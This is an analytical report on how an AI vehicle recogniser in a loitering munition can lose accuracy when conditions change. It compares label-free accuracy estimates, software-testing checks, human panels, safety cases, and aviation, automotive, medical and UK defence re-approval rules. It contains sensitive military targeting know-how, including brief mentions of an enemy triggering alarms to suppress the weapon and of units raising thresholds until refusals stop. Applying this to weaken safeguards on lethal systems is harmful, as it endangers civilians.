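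A change in meaning, as when displaced families climb into an abandoned army truck, does not show in the image. The truck still looks like those in the training data, so the detector does not flag it and the batch scores do not change. Improving these monitors would not help. The warning has to come from a person watching the truck, or from reports about who has been using the road.

### What to do on an alarm, and what it costs

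If the detector flags a single object, the simplest response is for the munition to abstain, which means leaving that object alone and continuing its search. Rainey and colleagues' results show what this might achieve. Their most accurate network misclassified 172 of 1,345 real pictures. Refusing every flagged picture would have removed 96 of those errors, raising accuracy from 87% on all the pictures to 92% on the rest, but it would also have discarded 336 correct answers. Across the four networks, abstaining raised accuracy by about 2 to 7 percentage points and discarded 16–32% of the pictures.

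Suppose a monitor sorted the invented munition's winter alarms equally well, rejecting 56% of the false ones and 29% of the correct ones. That would leave 136 of the 190 correct alarms and 43 of the 98 false ones. The share of alarms that were correct would rise from 66% to 76%, but the munition would pass over 54 lawful targets. About one strike in four would still hit something that was not a lawful target.

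The munition could instead refer the decision to a human operator. Amoroso and colleagues regard the operator as a fail-safe, because a person would not mistake a bus for an ostrich. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final strike decision to an operator. The operator needs a working radio link, enough time, and more information than the recogniser had. Even then the operator may be wrong, as the analysts in the Pentagon's comparison with Maven were about 16% of the time. The munition also needs a default in case the link fails, and for a weapon that hunts vehicles near towns the safe default is not to strike.

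That default would be wrong for some weapons. If a ship's gun abstained because an incoming missile looked unfamiliar, the ship could be lost, and few civilian objects approach a warship at a missile's speed. The right response therefore depends on how much harm a wrong strike and a missed one would each cause, and the reviewers should settle it before the weapon enters service. Otherwise a unit whose munitions keep refusing targets will be tempted to raise the threshold until the refusals stop. An enemy might also try to set off alarms deliberately to keep the weapon from firing.

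A batch alarm applies to every munition with the same software. Grounding them all until engineers have run new tests is the cautious response, but it deprives the army of the weapon just when conditions have changed, and Maven's recovery in Ukraine was not immediate. The army could instead keep using the munition only in areas it has cleared of civilians, but it would still have to watch for a fall in the hit rate. In the earlier example of cleared areas, with ten civilian vehicles for every 200 lawful targets, 95% of what the recogniser flagged was a lawful target, even if it flagged every civilian vehicle. If snow also cut the hit rate from 95% to 30%, that share would drop to 86%.

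## Estimating accuracy when the right answers are unknown

An army can detect unfamiliar pictures without knowing how often its recogniser is wrong. Several research groups have tried to estimate that error rate from what an army would have early in a deployment: the recogniser, the scored results of the original tests, and field pictures that nobody has labelled with the right answer. Some of their estimates come within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. But each method depends on an assumption about what has changed, and an army can rarely confirm that assumption from unlabelled pictures.

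### Reweighting the test results

The simplest method weights each test result to reflect how common that kind of vehicle is in the field. On the summer range, the invented munition's recogniser flagged 0.5% of cars and 5.5% of tractors, and there were nine cars to each tractor. If the winter pictures show equal numbers of cars and tractors, engineers multiply each car result by 0.5/0.9 and each tractor result by 0.5/0.1. This gives the correct false-alarm rate of 3%.

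Each test picture x gets the weight p_field(x)/p_test(x), which is how common such pictures are in the field divided by how common they are in the test. The estimated error rate is the weighted share of wrong answers. The method assumes covariate shift, which means that the mix of pictures may change but a given picture is as likely to show a lawful target as it was before. The tests must also have covered every kind of picture that turns up in the field, because if nobody tested a tractor in snow, for example, there is no result to reweight.

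Under the opposite assumption, label shift, tanks and tractors each look the same as before but their proportions have changed. Engineers can then work out the new proportions from the recogniser's answers. If p is the share of lawful targets, the munition should flag 0.95p + 0.01(1 − p) of all vehicles. In the winter towns it flags 2.88%, so p is 2%, and about 66% of the flagged vehicles are lawful targets. This technique is called black box shift estimation, and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests it for medical software.

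However, the munition would also flag 2.88% of vehicles if there were no lawful targets on the road and snow had raised its false-alarm rate to 2.88%. In that case every alarm would be wrong. Engineers must therefore know what kind of shift has occurred to choose the right calculation.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured how far off an accuracy estimate can be when it assumes the wrong kind of change. They estimated the F1 score of a program that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. When customers really had become less active, reweighting was off by only 0.01. When a simulated database fault recorded half the customers as inactive, it was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming that nothing had changed. An army could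 face the same difficulty if engines began to look cold to its heat sensor, because the drivers might have switched them off or the sensor might be failing.

### Using the recogniser's confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method called average thresholded confidence. Engineers set a confidence threshold so that the share of test pictures scoring below it equals the share the recogniser got wrong. The share of field pictures scoring below the same threshold is the estimated error rate in the field. If the recogniser got 3% of test pictures wrong and 8% of field pictures score below the threshold, the estimate is 8%.

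Garg and colleagues report average errors of 0.4 to 5.8 points on most of their image and text collections. Their method did worse when familiar categories contained new kinds of object, as would happen if a "truck" category included models missing from the training data. Even the better version of the method was off by about 7 to 18 points in those cases.

The method works only if confidence has the same relationship to errors in the field as it had in the test. That relationship can change even when every vehicle looks the same as before. On the summer range, 50 of the munition's 4,800 alarms were false, so engineers applying the method to alarms alone would set the threshold so that 50 alarms fall below it. Suppose 25 of those are false and 25 are correct. In winter, 98 of 288 alarms are false, or 34%, but only about 50 score below the threshold, so the method estimates 17%. A program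 as overconfident as the Air Force one that Simpson described could lead to a much larger underestimate.

Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, found larger errors at sea. They used radar recordings of cargo ships and steel buoys near Yantai, China, taken over almost three days as the sea state changed, and added one simulated target. They trained eight detectors on one recording each and tested every detector on the 70 other recordings, which gave 560 estimates. Estimates from average thresholded confidence were off by an average of 27 points when the detectors only had to report whether a target was present, and by 31–32 points when they also had to distinguish four types. These averages weight mild and severe failures equally. The estimates were usually too optimistic, especially for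 the detectors performing worst.

Zang and colleagues' method compares the detector's answers with the proportions of each class in the training data. If a tenth of the training examples contained a target but the detector reports targets in a third of the new examples, many of its answers are probably wrong. The method estimates the error rate as the smallest amount of probability that would have to move between classes to restore the training proportions. Estimates from two versions of the method were off by 2–10 percentage points.

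The method works only if the true proportions have stayed roughly the same. That is plausible for buoys, but in the winter towns lawful targets fell from 50% of vehicles to 2%. If the recogniser were certain of every answer, the method would estimate the recogniser's error rate at 47%, when the true rate is 1.1%.

A theorem in the same paper may be more useful to an army. Zang and colleagues prove that a recogniser's error rate is at least as large as the gap between the proportions it reports and the true ones. Suppose scouts establish that 200 of the 10,000 vehicles on the winter roads are lawful targets, and the recogniser flags 288. Then at least 88 of the alarms, or 31%, must be false, however the snow has changed the images. The scouts have to count the lawful targets correctly, which includes noticing that some army trucks now carry families, but they don't need to identify which vehicles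 the recogniser flagged.

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) correct confidence scores separately for each class, because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. This lets their tool estimate the share of alarms that are right as well as overall accuracy. They claim 43% less estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. But they mainly consider changes in how images are acquired, such as a different scanner. Those changes are more like a new heat sensor than a change in who is using a truck.

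### Agreement between models

Engineers can measure how often two networks give the same answer without knowing whether the answer is right. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) plotted how often many pairs of networks agreed on familiar pictures against how often they agreed on shifted ones. They first applied a probit transformation, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. On many collections of pictures, the points lay close to a straight line, and the networks' accuracy, plotted the same way, lay on nearly the same line.

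Engineers can therefore fit a line to the agreement rates and use it to predict accuracy:

Φ⁻¹(field accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(test accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation, and a and b are the slope and intercept of the agreement line. Baek and colleagues found a slope of 0.766 and an intercept of −0.266 for small photographs with simulated snow. For a network that scored 97% on clear photographs, this line gives an estimate of about 88% in snow, and the line fitted to the networks' real accuracy gives 87%.

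A refined version was off by 0.3 to 3.9 points on the collections where the line held, and by about 5 points on images of tumour tissue and pictures from wildlife cameras, where it did not. Engineers can see this failure without labels because the agreement points are scattered too, which gives them some warning that the estimate is unreliable. They also don't need dozens of separately trained networks, because estimates made with copies saved during a single training run were off by about 2 to 4 points.

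Baek and colleagues do not claim that the pattern is universal, and they leave explaining it to future work. The pattern could mislead an army if all the networks made the same mistake. They might all recognise the abandoned trucks as army trucks, as they did in the summer test, even though the trucks now carry families. Agreement would then remain high and the estimate would barely change.

### The suitability filter

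Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, ask only whether accuracy in the field has fallen by more than an acceptable margin. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute 12 signals from the recogniser's output for each picture, such as its highest confidence and the gap between its two likeliest answers.
2. Use a separate set of labelled pictures to fit a formula that converts these signals into the probability that an answer is correct.
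3. Average this probability over the test pictures and over the field pictures.
4. Presume that field accuracy is worse by more than the margin. Return "suitable" if the data give strong evidence against this, and "inconclusive" if they do not.

This presumption is appropriate for weapons because an army with too few pictures would get "inconclusive" rather than an approval. Pouget and colleagues set the margin at zero in nearly 29,000 trials on satellite images of land use. The filter never returned "suitable" in the about 8,400 trials where accuracy had fallen by more than three points, but it sometimes did when accuracy had fallen by less.

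The guarantee against false approvals holds only if the estimated probabilities match the real ones in the field, or if engineers know how far off they are. Pouget and colleagues suggest measuring the error by labelling a small sample of field data. Suppose the filter estimates 96% accuracy in the field but the labelled sample shows 90%. If the estimate for the test data was accurate, engineers would have to tighten the margin by six points. To label the sample, they would also have to find out what the vehicles really were, which is hard to do.

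Pouget and colleagues say the filter doesn't handle label shift, deliberate deception, or safety-critical uses where each individual decision matters. These limits rule out relying on it here. For example, the munition's overall accuracy is higher in the winter towns than on the summer range, so even a perfect version of the filter would approve it there, although one alarm in three is false.

### Two regions with identical pictures

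A better algorithm could reduce some of these errors, but the rest come from missing information. Suppose a pickup truck is a lawful target when it carries fighters but not when it carries a family.

1. In region A, 90% of pickups carry fighters and 10% carry families. In region B the proportions are reversed. The pictures from the two regions are identical.
2. A recogniser flags every pickup. In region A, 10% of its alarms are false, and in region B, 90% are.
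3. An estimation method receives the field pictures, the recogniser's answers and the old test results. All of these are the same for both regions.
4. The method must therefore give the same estimate for both. An estimate of 10% is right for A and 80 points too low for B. An estimate of 50% is 40 points out in both, and no other number does better in the worse case.

More pictures would not help, because they would be identical too. Combining several methods would not help either, because they would all use the same evidence. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about the recogniser, its accuracy can be determined only if what is known about the shift also determines how likely each picture is to belong to each class. They add that an army that knew it faced either covariate shift or label shift could not always tell which, and the two would imply different error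 rates.

The result is related to older work on domain adaptation, which means learning in one setting for use in another. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues, 2010) studies when a classifier trained in one setting can be expected to work elsewhere. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines which assumptions such learning needs. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) sets out impossibility theorems from this research, which show that a learner may be wrong more than half the time even if the pictures from two settings look similar and covariate shift holds. For the learning to succeed, there must also be a single rule that works well in both settings.

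No rule that uses only the picture can classify the pickups accurately in both region A and region B, because its error rates in the two regions add up to 100%. An army also can't tell from unlabelled pictures whether a good rule exists, because that depends on the right answers in the field.

Other information can settle the question quickly. If scouts found out who was in ten randomly chosen pickups, the chance that half or more would point to the wrong region would be less than 1 in 500. The argument matters most for trucks and people, and much less for tanks.

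### Checks from software testing

Software testers often have no independent way of knowing what a program's correct output should be, which they call the oracle problem. One response is metamorphic testing, in which they change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then check for that effect. Leest and colleagues note that testers of machine learning already use such checks, mostly before deployment.

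Adding simulated snow to a picture does not change whether the vehicle in it is a tractor or a tank. If the recogniser's answer changes, at least one of its two answers is wrong, and testers know this even if they can't tell what the vehicle is. If they add snow to 1,000 field pictures and the answer changes for 40, at least 40 of the 2,000 answers are wrong. The proof fails if the snow is so thick that nobody could recognise the vehicle, or if the simulation looks nothing like real snow.

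Passing the snow test proves much less than failing it, because a recogniser that called every vehicle a tank would also pass. Testers can add checks that should change the answer, such as editing the vehicle out of the image and leaving the ground. If the recogniser still raises the alarm, it may have learned the background instead of the vehicle. Checks of this kind would not help with the abandoned trucks.

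Some researchers score a detector by its consistency. Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, alter each picture in several ways and measure how well the boxes the detector draws around objects overlap across these versions. They report over 90% "congruence" with three measures that require labels, in controlled experiments on two public collections. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) also uses artificially corrupted pictures to learn how such scores relate to performance. That relationship may not hold for damage that the corruptions don't imitate, and a consistently wrong detector can still score well.

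Differential testing compares two programs that should give the same answer. If two recognisers disagree on 12% of vehicles, at least one is wrong about each of those vehicles, so their error rates add up to at least 12%. This means at least one recogniser is wrong on 6% or more of vehicles, but the test doesn't show which one. One might make no errors and the other be wrong on 12%, or each might be wrong on 6%.

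Agreement between two systems sets no upper limit on their error rates, because both may make the same mistake. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) measured this for two automated agents that triage cases. One was wrong on 19.3% of cases and the other on 19.7%. Both were wrong on 13.4%, compared with the 3.8% expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. Exactly one was therefore wrong on about 12% of cases. Without the right answers, disagreement on those cases would have proved only that at least one agent had an error rate of at least 6%, less than a third of the true rate.

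Using more accurate models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models were more likely to make the same mistakes as one another. Vehicle recognisers are a different kind of model, but two trained on the same summer pictures could have a similar problem. An army would learn more by comparing systems with different sensors, such as a camera and a radar.

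Researchers have tried to derive an upper limit on the recogniser's error in the field by searching for the model whose disagreement with the recogniser increases most from test data to field data. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that if the search fails to find the largest disagreement, the calculated limit can be lower than the true error.

### Panels of lawyers and officers

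An army could also ask a panel to label field pictures and treat the panel's labels as the correct answers. When the Pentagon compared human analysts with Maven, the analysts identified 84% of objects correctly. If three panel members each did as well and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority label would be correct about 93% of the time.

Whether that is good enough depends on what the army wants to measure. Suppose such a panel labelled all 10,000 vehicles in the winter towns. If the munition were scored against those labels, about 36% of its alarms would appear false, close to the true 34%. But its hit rate would appear to be 21% when it is really 95%. This is because the panel would mislabel 7% of the 9,800 civilian vehicles as lawful targets, and these 686 vehicles would far outnumber the 200 real targets.

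Even the figure for false alarms could be wrong, because vehicles that confuse a recogniser may confuse people too. If the panel also mistook half of the falsely flagged vehicles for lawful targets, it would estimate the share of false alarms at only 22%. Giving the panel more information than the recogniser had, such as a longer video or reports from the road, would reduce this risk. If the panel saw only a picture of the abandoned truck, its members could all agree and still be wrong.

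Written scenarios avoid the problem of identifying objects because the author states the facts. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, announced a field manual of such scenarios for April 2026. The manual covers possible uses of lethal autonomous weapons in air, land and naval warfare, in both international and internal conflicts. Each scenario comes with questions about compliance with the law of war, so a state would still have to work out answers before testers could use the scenario to score a weapon. UNIDIR intends the manual partly to help states find where their interpretations agree and differ.

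Scenarios are well suited to shifts in meaning. In one scenario, a town could be using an abandoned army truck to carry displaced families. If the panel agrees that the truck is protected, engineers can find the fault without estimating accuracy. The munition would attack the truck because such trucks fit its target profile. But engineers can't learn from the scenario how many trucks near the real towns carry families.

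When members of a panel disagree about a picture, they may differ over what the object is or over how much certainty the law requires. A Norwegian and a French lawyer, for example, might disagree because their states require different degrees of certainty. Organisers can tell which by asking each member what the picture shows, how sure they are, and then whether an attack would be lawful. If a scenario states all the facts, disagreement suggests that members interpret the law differently or judge matters such as military advantage differently.

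Averaging those answers would hide the disagreement. Testers could report the weapon's score under each state's standard, or exclude disputed cases from those the weapon may decide alone. Disagreement over whether a person is a civilian may also show the kind of doubt that triggers the presumption of civilian status in Article 50(1).

### The methods applied to the winter towns

The table applies each method to the invented munition, using the same numbers as above.

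| Method | What has to be true | What it gives in the winter towns | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting for label shift | Each kind of vehicle looks as it did in the test | 66% of alarms right, which is correct | The error rate if snow has changed the pictures |
| Average thresholded confidence, on alarms | Confidence relates to errors as it did in the test | 17% of alarms false in the example, when 34% are | How many errors the recogniser makes with high confidence |
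| Agreement between models | Accuracy follows the agreement line | An estimate of overall accuracy | The share of alarms that are right, or mistakes all the models share |
| Matching training proportions | The share of lawful targets is unchanged | 47% of vehicles misclassified, when 1.1% are | Anything reliable after a large change in proportions |
| Comparing alarms with a count by scouts | The count is correct | At least 31% of alarms false | The most that could be false |
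| Suitability filter | Estimated probabilities are accurate in the field | "Suitable", if it works perfectly | Whether false alarms are acceptable |
| Metamorphic testing | The change to the picture leaves the right answer known | Proof of some errors, if answers change | That unchanged answers are right |
| Differential testing | The two recognisers should give the same answer | A minimum error rate for the worse one | A maximum for either |
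| Panel labelling pictures | The pictures contain enough information | About 36% of alarms false, if its mistakes are unrelated to the recogniser's | Who is inside a truck, if nothing visible shows it |
| Panel judging scenarios | The stated facts match the real situation | Proof that the profile covers a protected truck | How often such trucks appear |

A lower bound on a weapon's error rate can be enough to stop using it. If officials had approved the munition only where at least nine in ten alarms would be right, the scouts' count would show that it no longer met that condition. To approve it for the winter towns, officials would need an upper bound. They could get one by identifying a random sample of civilian vehicles on those roads and checking the munition's response to each. If about 300 vehicles produced no false alarms, officials could be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate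 was below 1%. But at a 1% rate, one winter alarm in three would still be false, so they would need a much larger sample to approve the munition under the nine-in-ten condition.

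## How aviation, road vehicles and medicine re-approve changed systems

Aircraft, cars and medical devices also change after approval, and so do the places where people use them. Civilian regulators have spent decades deciding which changes need a new approval. They have an advantage over armies because somebody usually finds out later whether a civilian system was right.

### Aviation and the assumptions behind a certificate

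A regulator approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Under rules that Europe and the United States largely share, the manufacturer must then classify every later change to the design as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that matters to airworthiness, and the manufacturer can often approve it under its own procedures. Any other change is major and usually goes to the regulator. If a major change is also "significant", the manufacturer generally has to show that the changed parts meet current rules, even if the original aircraft was approved under older ones. If a redesign is so extensive that engineers would have to investigate nearly the whole aircraft again, it needs a new certificate.

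A change can count as significant when the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. This is a better trigger than the one in the American directive on autonomous weapons, which is whether a modified weapon "substantially" differs from the approved one, because officials can check an assumption against the facts, provided someone wrote it down.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how re-approval can fail. The American regulator approved it as a change to a design from the 1960s. New flight-control software could push the nose down when one sensor gave a false reading. Boeing documented its assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, but had not tested that assumption with all the cockpit alerts that a faulty sensor would set off. The assumption proved wrong in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

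The classification rules cover changes to the aircraft, while other rules cover the conditions it flies in. The flight manual sets limits on temperature, for example, and airlines need separate permission for some operations, such as landing in very poor visibility. If a danger emerges in service, the regulator can order airlines to repair the aircraft, restrict its use or stop flying it.

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, is extending this approach to machine learning. Its guidance distinguishes the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system will work, from the operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed the learned component. For the invented loitering munition, "grassland in summer" would belong to the first. The second would have to describe what reaches the sensors, such as the viewing angle and the contrast between a warm engine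 and the ground. Translating the first into the second is difficult, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA gives developers only limited guidance on how to do it. If engineers leave ground temperature out of the design domain, a change from summer to winter may appear to break no limit.

In 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover AI that assists people and AI that works alongside them, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular parts of aviation. Neither category of AI fits a weapon that chooses targets alone after launch. In a 2026 paper, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational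 domain", as well as robustness tests, performance monitoring, and configuration control, which means keeping track of exactly which version is in use.

Engineers can often check a system's output against a known correct answer. If a camera-based landing aid places the runway 20 metres too far left, surveyors' measurements of the runway will reveal the error. People checking an autonomous weapon have no comparable record of which trucks on a wartime road are civilian and which are lawful targets.

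### Road vehicles and hazards without a fault

Traditional safety engineering focuses on parts that break. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when every part of a driverless car is working. For example, low sun might hide a pedestrian from a camera that has no defect, and the car could hit them. The standard calls the camera's weakness a functional insufficiency and the low sun a triggering condition. A false engagement by the munition could happen the same way. The recogniser is weak at telling tractors from personnel carriers, frozen ground exposes that weakness, and a technician inspecting the munition would find nothing to repair.

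ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Engineers reduce the known hazards by redesigning the car or restricting its use. They search for unknown ones in simulations and on the road, and continue searching after the car goes on sale. Kwik's drone misread a clothing pattern from one angle, an unknown hazard that the first reports of mistaken strikes could have revealed.

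UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for vehicles without a human driver, requires the manufacturer to write a safety case and have independent assessors examine it, rather than prescribing a fixed set of tests. A safety case is an assurance case, like those in the Pentagon's guidebook, about safety. Its argument starts from a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each rests on evidence or a stated assumption. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), part of its safety policy, a safety case covers only "a given application within a defined operating environment".

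UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits, each tied to a particular claim. Suppose the manufacturer claims that its cars leave cyclists enough room, and the indicator counts how often a car passes within a metre of one. If the count exceeds the limit, the claim is false, which an accident count would not show until a car hit somebody. The manufacturer then has to change the car, narrow the conditions of use or find better evidence.

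The newest international rules also depend on safety cases. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, document a safety case and monitor the vehicles after sale. A Japanese delegate who helped lead the work said the rules rely more on this documentation and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a GlobalAutoRegs session report. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules set no single performance figure.

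Who decides whether a modified road vehicle is acceptable depends on the country. In much of the world a government authority approves each vehicle type, and under the UN's usual procedure the manufacturer must notify that authority of a modification. The authority then extends the approval or asks for more tests. In the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can act afterwards. The treatment of software changes still needs work, since a May 2026 list of topics on GlobalAutoRegs includes "system updates and thresholds".

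Changes in the surroundings come to light mainly through reports. The draft rules required manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences and to fit cars with recorders, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The recordings often show what the car failed to recognize at first. A car that is unsure about a distant shape usually drives closer, so an engineer can see from later images that it was a cyclist. The invented munition gets a closer look only at what it is about to destroy, so it collects no close images to show whether it was right to ignore other vehicles.

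Nobody yet knows how well the UN rules on automated driving will work. Stefano Ammirati of the motoring federation FIA calls them a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

### Medicine and changes agreed in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers that retrain their software every few months would have to apply repeatedly, so the FDA lets them submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

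Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarises the three parts of a plan, which describe the intended changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them, and assess their effects. For example, the plan for an imaginary program that flags suspicious areas on breast scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it for a second model of scanner, on condition that it misses no more cancers than before on either scanner. If the new version meets that condition, the manufacturer can install it without another application; otherwise, the old version stays in use.

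The FDA decides once whether to approve the plan, and the manufacturer then decides whether each update meets it. The manufacturer cannot lower the standard after seeing disappointing results. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance also shows when a change still needs a new application. For example, using the breast-scan program to look for lung disease would need one because that is a different use.

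A change plan covers changes the manufacturer makes. Accuracy can also drift when the software stays the same but a hospital's patients, equipment or working habits change. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in practice and how to detect such drift, but the request imposed no new duties.

Doctors can often find out later whether the program was right. Suppose it reads 10,000 scans, 60 of which show a cancer, and flags 500, including 51 of the 60. Further examinations and biopsies will show within weeks that 51 of the 500 flags were right. The nine missed cancers take longer to find, because doctors seldom take a biopsy from a patient whose scan looks normal. Some will appear at the next screening and others when the patient falls ill. An army that inspects only wrecks similarly doesn't learn which targets its weapon wrongly passed over,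 but a hospital will probably see its patients again.

Treatment can also destroy the evidence needed to check a program's warning. If a program warns that a patient is about to develop a dangerous infection, and the patient stays well after doctors give antibiotics at once, the doctors can't tell whether the drug worked or the warning was wrong. Similarly, a strike can leave too little behind to tell whether the weapon identified its target correctly.

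### A safety case for the invented munition

Suppose officials approve the munition on the main claim that at least nine in ten of its alarms over summer grassland are for lawful targets. Five smaller claims support this main claim. For each claim, the table gives the evidence, an indicator that would show the claim was in doubt, and its status in the winter towns, where half the civilian vehicles are now tractors.

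| Claim | Evidence | Indicator | Winter towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The recogniser flags 95% of lawful targets, 0.5% of cars and 5.5% of tractors | Tests on the summer range | Ten or more unfamiliar objects in 200 | In doubt, because snow changes the images |
| 2. At least nine in ten civilian vehicles are cars | Traffic counts | Tractors exceed one in ten | False, because half are tractors |
| 3. At least 8.7% of all vehicles are lawful targets | Reconnaissance before each launch | The latest count is below 8.7% | False, because only 2% are |
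| 4. Every vehicle that fits the target profile is in enemy military use | Intelligence reports | One report of civilians using such a vehicle | False, because a town is using abandoned army trucks |
| 5. Commanders learn of a broken claim before the next launch | Exercises with the reporting system | A report arrives after a launch | In doubt, if the enemy jams communications |

If claim 2 or claim 3 failed, an official who looked only at the recogniser's test results would see no reason to reopen the approval. The safety case lists what else had to be true for those results to support the main claim, so an official who checked it would find a reason.

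The claims also depend on one another. The 8.7% limit in claim 3 assumes the 1% false-alarm rate that results from claims 1 and 2. With equal numbers of cars and tractors, the rate is 3%, and lawful targets would have to make up about 22% of the traffic for nine in ten alarms to be right. A road where they make up 10% satisfies claim 3, but if half of the civilian vehicles are tractors, only 78% of the alarms are right. Separate limits on each indicator are therefore not enough, and someone has to recalculate the other limits when one assumption fails.

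Claim 4 is the hardest to monitor. In the basic winter example, the munition produced 288 alarms from 10,000 vehicles, and 190 of those alarms were for lawful targets. If 20 of the 200 supposed targets were abandoned trucks with families inside, the munition would flag 19 of them, just as it would if soldiers were inside. It would still produce 288 alarms, and no onboard measurement would reveal that only 171 of them, or 59%, were now for lawful targets.

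A safety case also lets engineers trace each change to the claims it could affect, which is called change-impact analysis. A new heat sensor affects claim 1, so they must repeat the range tests and reset the measure of what counts as unfamiliar, but they don't need to count the traffic again. A move towards towns affects claims 2 and 3. An enemy retreat affects claim 4, which range tests can't restore. But engineers can follow only the connections that somebody has recorded. If nobody connected idling tractors with the recogniser's error rate, engineers using the analysis would wrongly approve a winter launch near farms.

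The officials also have to make the approval conditional on the claims and state what happens if one fails, because a broken claim does not reopen an approval by itself. They might suspend the munition's use in that area until somebody repairs the argument, for example by testing in snow to restore claim 1.

### Borrowing the change plan

A change plan is part of the answer to Shanahan's question about who would test updates during a war, because reviewers could set the tests beforehand. For the munition, a plan might let engineers retrain the recogniser on pictures of snow but not change the target profile or the sensors. The new version would have to flag no more than 0.5% of cars and 5.5% of tractors in snow, find at least 90% of tanks, and do no worse than the old one on the summer recordings. A team near the front could then run the tests and install the update without waiting for senior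 officials.

Comparing the new version with the old one is a regression test, which checks that a change has not damaged something that used to work. Overall rates can hide such damage. Suppose each version wrongly flags 110 of 2,000 recorded tractors as targets, but only 50 tractors are flagged by both. The false-alarm rate is still 5.5%, yet the new version flags 60 tractors that the old one ignored. If all 60 are of one make that is common around the next town, the update could be far more dangerous there. Engineers should examine those 60 recordings individually, and the plan could forbid installation until they have.

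The plan would help less with an unexpected enemy tactic. If the enemy put tyres on its tanks, as in McKee and Colclough's scenario, the prepared recordings would contain no such tanks, though those of civilian vehicles would still be useful. Adding trucks to the target profile should fall outside any such plan, because it changes what the weapon is for.

### What British and American military rules already require

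British policy already contains many of these ideas. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, requires a clearly defined operational design domain for the AI. Testers must cover that domain, including its boundaries and realistic unusual cases, and show that the system behaves safely when inputs fall outside it. After an update, they must test both old and new behaviour. When the armed forces adopt a robotic system built for civilian use, they must identify the "military delta", the differences between the conditions it was designed for and military ones, and test for any loss of performance.

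JSP 936 also requires users to check that the surroundings remain within the approved domain and that the AI still performs acceptably. For the munition, an army could check the surroundings with a thermometer, a map and a traffic count. Checking performance requires correct answers to compare with the AI's, and the policy does not explain where to get them. If a system operates outside acceptable bounds, the armed forces must take it out of use until the appropriate level of authority has reviewed it.

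The UK Ministry of Defence lets projects tailor these requirements where compliance is impossible, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. The policy's cover note calls it "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist in 2024. The Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook to help. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, the handbook advises treating assurance as a repeated cycle and provides templates for "model cards", which are documents updated over time that record a model's purpose, performance and limits. Engineers could use such a card to pass the five claims about the munition to the commander.

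Cases with either of the two highest of five risk ratings go for decision to the ministry's second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally to ministers. The organisation concerned decides cases rated moderate or minor. The rating counts only the risk that would remain if the safeguards worked as intended. If officials assume that somebody will always check the trucks for families, they may give the munition too low a rating for a place where nobody can check.

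Britain's general safety policy has a broader trigger for reconsidering a risk. The UK Ministry of Defence tells those in charge to refer a risk upwards when new information, operational changes or reported occurrences make it more likely or more severe. This could cover snow, the movement of refugees, or a fault the weapon always had. Most legal triggers for a new weapon review cover none of these. The ministry's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026) also recommends, as good practice, evaluating equipment against approved performance envelopes at key stages of a project.

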